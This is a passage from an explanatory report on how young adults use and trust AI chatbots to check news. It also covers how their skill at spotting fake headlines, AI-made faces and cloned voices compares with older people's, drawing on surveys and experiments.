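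The survey's subject may have affected how respondents understood the question. The survey explored how young people use AI in schoolwork and wider life, for *Britain's Greatest Education Opportunity Ever*, a report by the historian Anthony Seldon and the venture capitalist Tim Bunting. In the same survey, 38% agreed that they were better at using AI than their teachers, according to Greensheets' *Benefits of AI will be 'squandered' without urgent action, report warns* (2026). Respondents who had just been thinking about school may have compared AI with a teacher rather than a journalist.

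The other 53% didn't necessarily trust humans more, since some may have trusted both equally or had no opinion. The survey is good evidence that many young people in England are open to using AI to check content, but it can't show how many believe a chatbot that contradicts a post they like.

### Convenience or trust

Seldon and Bunting take the result as a sign that young people "are placing their trust in AI". Simon, by contrast, concludes from the nine-country survey that trust isn't central to why people rely on AI, and that they mainly see it as a way to get information with less effort. In that survey, 64% of respondents said they used AI because it gave faster and easier answers, and 56% because they could interact with it in ordinary language. Only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

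However, the 21% probably understates how much people trust chatbots. A person who thinks a chatbot is as reliable as a newspaper, but faster, would choose convenience and leave out reliability. In the same survey, 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, as did 72% of those who used it for news.

The Reuters Institute also found that in countries where more people trust chatbots for news, more people tend to use them for it, and this link is much stronger than for social media. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The 44% is well below Simon's 72%, but the two surveys covered different countries and may have worded the question differently.

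A rough calculation shows how far trust can explain use. Out of 100 people, about ten use chatbots for news each week. If 44% of those ten and 17% of the other 90 trust chatbots, the groups look like this:

| | Trust chatbots for news | Don't express trust |
|---|---|---|
| Use them for news | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Don't use them for news | 15.3 | 74.7 |

About 22% of people who trust chatbots use them for news, compared with 7% of the rest. But people evidently don't need to trust chatbots to use them for news, since more than half of the users don't express trust, and trust alone isn't enough to make most people start. Using chatbots may also build trust, if people get useful answers from them.

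Other surveys suggest that people can both value AI and doubt it. In a survey of UK adults by DSIT, the government's science and technology department, 47% saw easier access to information or advice as a benefit of AI, making it the most common answer, but 74% worried that the information might be inaccurate. Investment Week's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media* (2026) reports on a survey by the UK's financial regulator of people aged 18 to 40 who own investments or are considering investing. It found that 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for TV and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. But 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information. If the 56% and 73% figures cover the same people, at least 29% trust AI tools while knowing that they can be wrong.

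Convenience probably explains better than trust why someone opens a chatbot instead of reading three websites. Trust probably matters more once they have the answer, because it determines whether they look any further. For a minor news story, even an answer from a chatbot they only half trust may make them confident enough to stop looking. This would explain why people who say in surveys that they doubt AI don't necessarily check its answers.

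None of the surveys of people's reasons gives separate results for 18-to-24-year-olds. But convenience fits what the German students said about when and why they checked videos, and it also fits young adults' interest in simpler explanations.

### When a chatbot improves a judgement

Many students know from experience that chatbots make mistakes. Educate Magazine reports that 89% of British students who use AI for their studies had met problems with it, most commonly errors and made-up sources. This figure doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong. Even if a chatbot answered 99% of questions correctly, a student who asked it 200 questions would have an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

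A chatbot is worth consulting if it is right more often than the viewer on that kind of question. This is probably true for some images, since Kim and colleagues report that the leading AI models that can interpret images now recognise AI-made portraits better than young adults do. People do much worse with recent AI video, so a chatbot could help more there, but a model that recognises portraits may not do equally well with video.

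Viewers should be more cautious when a chatbot says an image is real. The detector in the *Unspectacular Feed* prototype missed most of the photos that AI had only partly edited, and a chatbot might have the same weakness. Even if the chatbot is right about the image, that doesn't show whether the claim beside it is true, so the viewer should ask it about the claim separately.

Chatbots should be most useful when reliable sources already agree, as they do on the side effects of a common medicine, and least useful just after an event, when there may be little to find except the posts the viewer wants to check. If a chatbot searches the web and finds three sites that describe the same fake clip, its answer adds no independent evidence. The viewer can find this out by opening the links, and will also spot a made-up source straight away.

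Which posts people choose to check also matters. As an invented example, suppose a young woman sees 80 true posts and 20 false ones. She believes 60 of the true posts and 10 of the false ones, and doubts the rest. Her chatbot is right about 90% of true posts and 90% of false ones, and she always accepts its answer.

| | True posts believed (of 80) | False posts believed (of 20) | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
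| She checks nothing | 60 | 10 | 0.25 |
| She checks the 30 posts she doubts | 78 | 11 | 0.43 |
| She checks all 100 posts | 72 | 2 | 0.80 |

Checking the posts she doubts makes her a much better judge, but almost entirely because she stops doubting true posts. She still believes all ten of the false posts she believed at the start, plus an eleventh that she had doubted until the chatbot wrongly told her it was true. To catch the false posts she believes, she would have to check posts she doesn't doubt. Nobody will do that for a whole feed, but she could do it for the few posts she is about to act on, such as a video that tells her to stop taking a medicine.

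## Whether young adults judge differently from older people

Most experiments on labels, notes and fakes used adults of all ages. Their averages can misrepresent young adults, because age makes a large difference on some tasks. Young adults are better than older people at recognising AI-made faces, but worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

### True and false headlines

The best evidence on headlines comes from *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 256,337 judgements from 31 US experiments. The 11,561 participants, aged 18 to 88, decided whether headlines were true or false and were right 68% of the time on average.

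Sultan and colleagues found that older participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Older participants were also more likely to call any headline false, which helps with false headlines but leads to mistakes about true ones. The researchers estimated this tendency separately from the ability to tell true from false, so greater suspicion alone can't explain the older participants' advantage. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* gives the youngest of the three age groups as 18 to 31, so it included many people older than 24.

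A larger international study also found that younger people did worse. The psychologist Friedrich Götz and colleagues gave the Misinformation Susceptibility Test to more than 66,000 people in 24 countries, according to the PANGEA Lab's *“Hot Paper” Spotlight* (2025). Generation Z, the youngest generation in the study, was more vulnerable to misinformation than older generations. So were people with less education, conservatives and people who weren't men.

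Sultan and colleagues suggest that older people may know more, have larger vocabularies or follow the news more closely. The last explanation fits young adults' lower interest in news. Participants also did better when headlines appeared with their source. Young adults get much of their news from feeds, where the source is often easy to miss, so they may do worse there than in these experiments.

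Older people who sign up for online studies may also be unusually good with computers, which would exaggerate their age group's advantage. However, *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* cites comparisons of online and offline studies suggesting that this makes little difference.

Older people are better judges, but they still share false stories. *One Dose Is Not Enough* cites research in which Americans over 65 were seven times as likely as those aged 18 to 29 to share political fake news. A study that measures only sharing could therefore make young adults look like the better judges.

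### AI-made faces, voices and videos

Young adults are better than older people at recognising AI-made faces. The table shows how accuracy varied with age in the online portrait test that Kim and colleagues report.

| Age | Portraits judged correctly |
|---|---|
| 20s | 88.5% |
| 30s | 87.7% |
| 40s | 80.5% |
| 50s | 71.8% |
| 60s | 65.9% |

No age group leaned much towards answering "real" or "AI". The older participants were simply worse at telling the two apart.

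The size of the age gap depends on the device and the images. Kim and Kim found that accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age among phone users and by 0.23 points among computer users. For a 40-year age difference, that comes to about 24 points on a phone and 9 on a computer, although few older people took the test on a computer. Accuracy also fell faster with age for portraits from ChatGPT-4o than for those from Imagen 3, and people of all ages found the ChatGPT-4o portraits harder. Among phone users, women did worse than men only in their 50s and 60s.

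Older people also did worse in a laboratory test, but young adults did badly too. In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed real and AI-made faces to 61 people aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89 in a brain scanner. Participants saw each face for three seconds, then had three more seconds to rate it. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real).

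| Age | Real faces | AI-made faces |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 37 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 60 to 89 | 0.17 | 1.28 |

Both groups judged the AI-made faces to be real more often than the real ones, and the gap was much wider in the older group. The AI-made faces came from StyleGAN2, an older generator, but the researchers had removed those with obvious faults and replaced every background with plain grey. Participants therefore had fewer clues than a typical profile picture would give them.

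Young adults' scores can differ as much between tests as young and older people's scores differ on the same test. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people aged 18 to 30, who saw each face for less than three seconds and judged 65% of the faces correctly. People in their twenties scored 23 percentage points higher in the portrait test, and that difference is about as large as the gap between people in their twenties and sixties within the portrait test. The portrait test had no time limit, attracted people who wanted a score, and used AI images from different generators.

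The same participants judged only 54% of voices correctly, which is barely better than guessing, since half of the voices were clones of real speakers. They could play each recording once. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that people recognised AI-generated voices as such about 60% of the time. Washburn and colleagues cite evidence that older adults find fake audio harder to detect than younger adults do. But if young adults are nearly guessing, they can't be much better at it than older adults.

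The evidence on video is less clear. Washburn and colleagues cite one study in which older adults did worse, but also a review that found no consistent link with age. The studies in that review weren't designed to compare ages, and some included few older people.

### Why age helps with some tasks and not others

Judging headlines probably takes different abilities from judging faces. Someone who has followed politics for 40 years may know that a minister lacks the power to do what a headline claims. That knowledge doesn't help with an unfamiliar face, where the viewer has to notice details such as overly smooth skin.

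Washburn and colleagues' participants differed in this way. The older group scored higher on tests of accumulated knowledge and vocabulary (116 against 108), but much lower on tests of abilities such as quick reasoning and memory (95 against 116). The researchers didn't test whether these scores explained the ratings of faces, so the link is only plausible. The psychologist Brian Cahill, a co-author of the study, made a similar point about news to the University of Florida (2022). He rejected the idea that older adults do worse "across the board", and the university noted that knowledge and experience grow with age even as some mental abilities decline.

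Judging a post that combines an AI-made picture with a false claim takes the ability to recognize the picture as AI-made and the ability to tell that the claim is false. A 20-year-old might recognize the picture but believe the claim, while a 65-year-old might doubt the claim but think the picture is real. Separate tests of headlines and portraits can't show who would judge the whole post better. To find out, researchers would have to show people of different ages true and false claims with both real and AI-made pictures, and ask about the picture and the claim separately.

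### Responses to labels

There's little evidence that AI labels affect young adults differently from older people. In the German experiment with Instagram posts, Pawelczyk and colleagues found no significant difference by age in how much either label lowered belief in AI images.

Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference, though. Within the margin of error, the effect of the "AI-generated" label could rise or fall by about 0.004 with each year of age. Over 20 years that adds up to 0.08, almost as much as the label's effect of 0.091. The estimate for the "Misleading" label is more precise. Only 20 of the 877 participants were 55 or older, so the experiment mainly compared young adults with people in their thirties and forties.

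Older participants believed AI images slightly more. Belief ratings rose by about 0.002 per year of age on a scale from 0 to 1, so a 45-year-old would rate an AI image about 0.05 higher than a 20-year-old would. But before participants had seen a label, older ones also gave higher ratings to unlabelled images, most of which were real photos. They may therefore have been more trusting of all pictures, rather than worse at spotting AI. After participants had seen a label, the age difference for unlabelled images almost disappeared.

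The experiment with AI-written policy arguments produced a different result. Gallegos and colleagues write in their abstract that their findings held regardless of age, but they report in their results that older people reacted more negatively to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as written by a human expert. They estimate the difference at 3.1 points on a 100-point scale, with an uncertainty range of 0.5 to 5.8.

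This is weak evidence that AI labels have less effect on young adults. The result is only just statistically significant, and age was one of five characteristics the researchers tested. It also compares an AI label with a human label, so older people may have been giving extra credit to a human expert rather than marking down the AI.

The Drexel research also can't show whether labels work less well on young adults than on older people, because it tested only people aged 18 to 25. Labels influenced some groups less than others, but all of those groups were young adults.

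### Comfort with AI-made news

Far more young adults than older people use chatbots to get news, but many still want a journalist in charge. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, fewer young adults were comfortable with news made mostly by AI than with news made mostly by a journalist with some help from AI.

Liking AI doesn't seem to make people better or worse at recognising it. Kim and Kim found no link between participants' attitudes to AI-generated images and videos and their accuracy on the portraits, though after adjusting for other factors they found a very small negative link among phone users. So even if young adults are more comfortable with AI than older people, that alone wouldn't explain why they recognise more AI-made faces.

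### How well people know their own skill

Young adults have some idea of how well they judge faces, but almost none of how well they judge voices. Ivory and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Average confidence was nearly the same for faces (3.74) and voices (3.79), although participants got far more faces right.

The researchers also measured whether participants were more confident when they were right. A score of 0.5 means that confidence does not predict accuracy, and 1 means that a person is always more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. The average was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices, so a young adult who feels sure that a voice note is genuine has little reason to rely on that feeling.

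Young adults may judge their own ability to spot fake news more realistically than older people do. In an article from Copenhagen Business School, the misinformation researcher Cecilie Steenbuch Traberg says that Generation Z know they are poor at spotting fake news, while older generations overestimate their ability. She bases this on the Misinformation Susceptibility Test. According to PsyPost, participants in the 24-country study rated their ability to distinguish real from fake news with a single answer, from "very poor" to "very good". No particular test score counts as "good", so these ratings can show that one generation rates itself lower than another with the same score, but not exactly how far anyone overrates themselves.

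Traberg points out that knowing they are bad at judging credibility doesn't protect young adults. It could help if doubt led them to check, but the German students often scrolled past videos they doubted without checking them.

### Age or generation

Young adults may judge differently from older people because of their age (an age effect) or because of when they grew up (a cohort effect). An age effect would disappear as today's young adults grow older, but a cohort effect would stay with them.

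Suppose 20-year-olds score 60% on a headline test in 2026 and 40-year-olds score 70%. If age alone causes the gap, today's 20-year-olds will score about 70% on an equally hard test in 2046, but if their generation alone causes it, they will still score about 60%. Results from 2026 can't separate the effects of age and generation, because everyone who is 20 that year was born at about the same time. Sorting people by generation, as Götz and colleagues did, doesn't solve this. Even a second test in 2046 would be hard to interpret if fakes had become more convincing for everyone.

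*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* cites three possible reasons why susceptibility to misinformation varies with age: cognitive decline, changes in whom people trust, and digital literacy. Cognitive decline is an age effect, but digital literacy is probably partly a cohort effect, since today's young adults grew up with the internet and will keep much of what they learned. If older people judge headlines better because they know more, young adults should improve with time. Young adults' advantage with AI-made faces may shrink with age, particularly if it depends on sharp perception.

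Experience with AI seems to explain little of the age gap in recognising faces. Among phone users in Kim and Kim's study, differences in how often people came across AI accounted for about 5% of the decline with age, and differences in confidence for about 17%. Confidence may not have improved performance, though, because participants rated it after the test, and those who found the test easy may have felt more confident as a result.

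Education is also hard to separate from age, because many young adults are still studying. Sultan and colleagues found no clear link between education and the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas Götz and colleagues found that less educated people did worse. The effect of education may be so small that only a very large study can detect it.

The link between age and believing misinformation also varies by country, and all the experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled were American. *One Dose Is Not Enough* cites research on COVID-19 misinformation that found a weak link with age in four of five countries, with Mexico the exception.

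Young adults also differ a great deal from one another. In Ivory and colleagues' face test, a fairly weak participant would have judged about 54% of faces correctly and a fairly strong one about 77%, though part of this gap is luck because each person saw only 40 faces. Skill at judging faces also barely predicted skill at judging voices, so a student who can spot an AI-made profile picture may still fall for a cloned voice.
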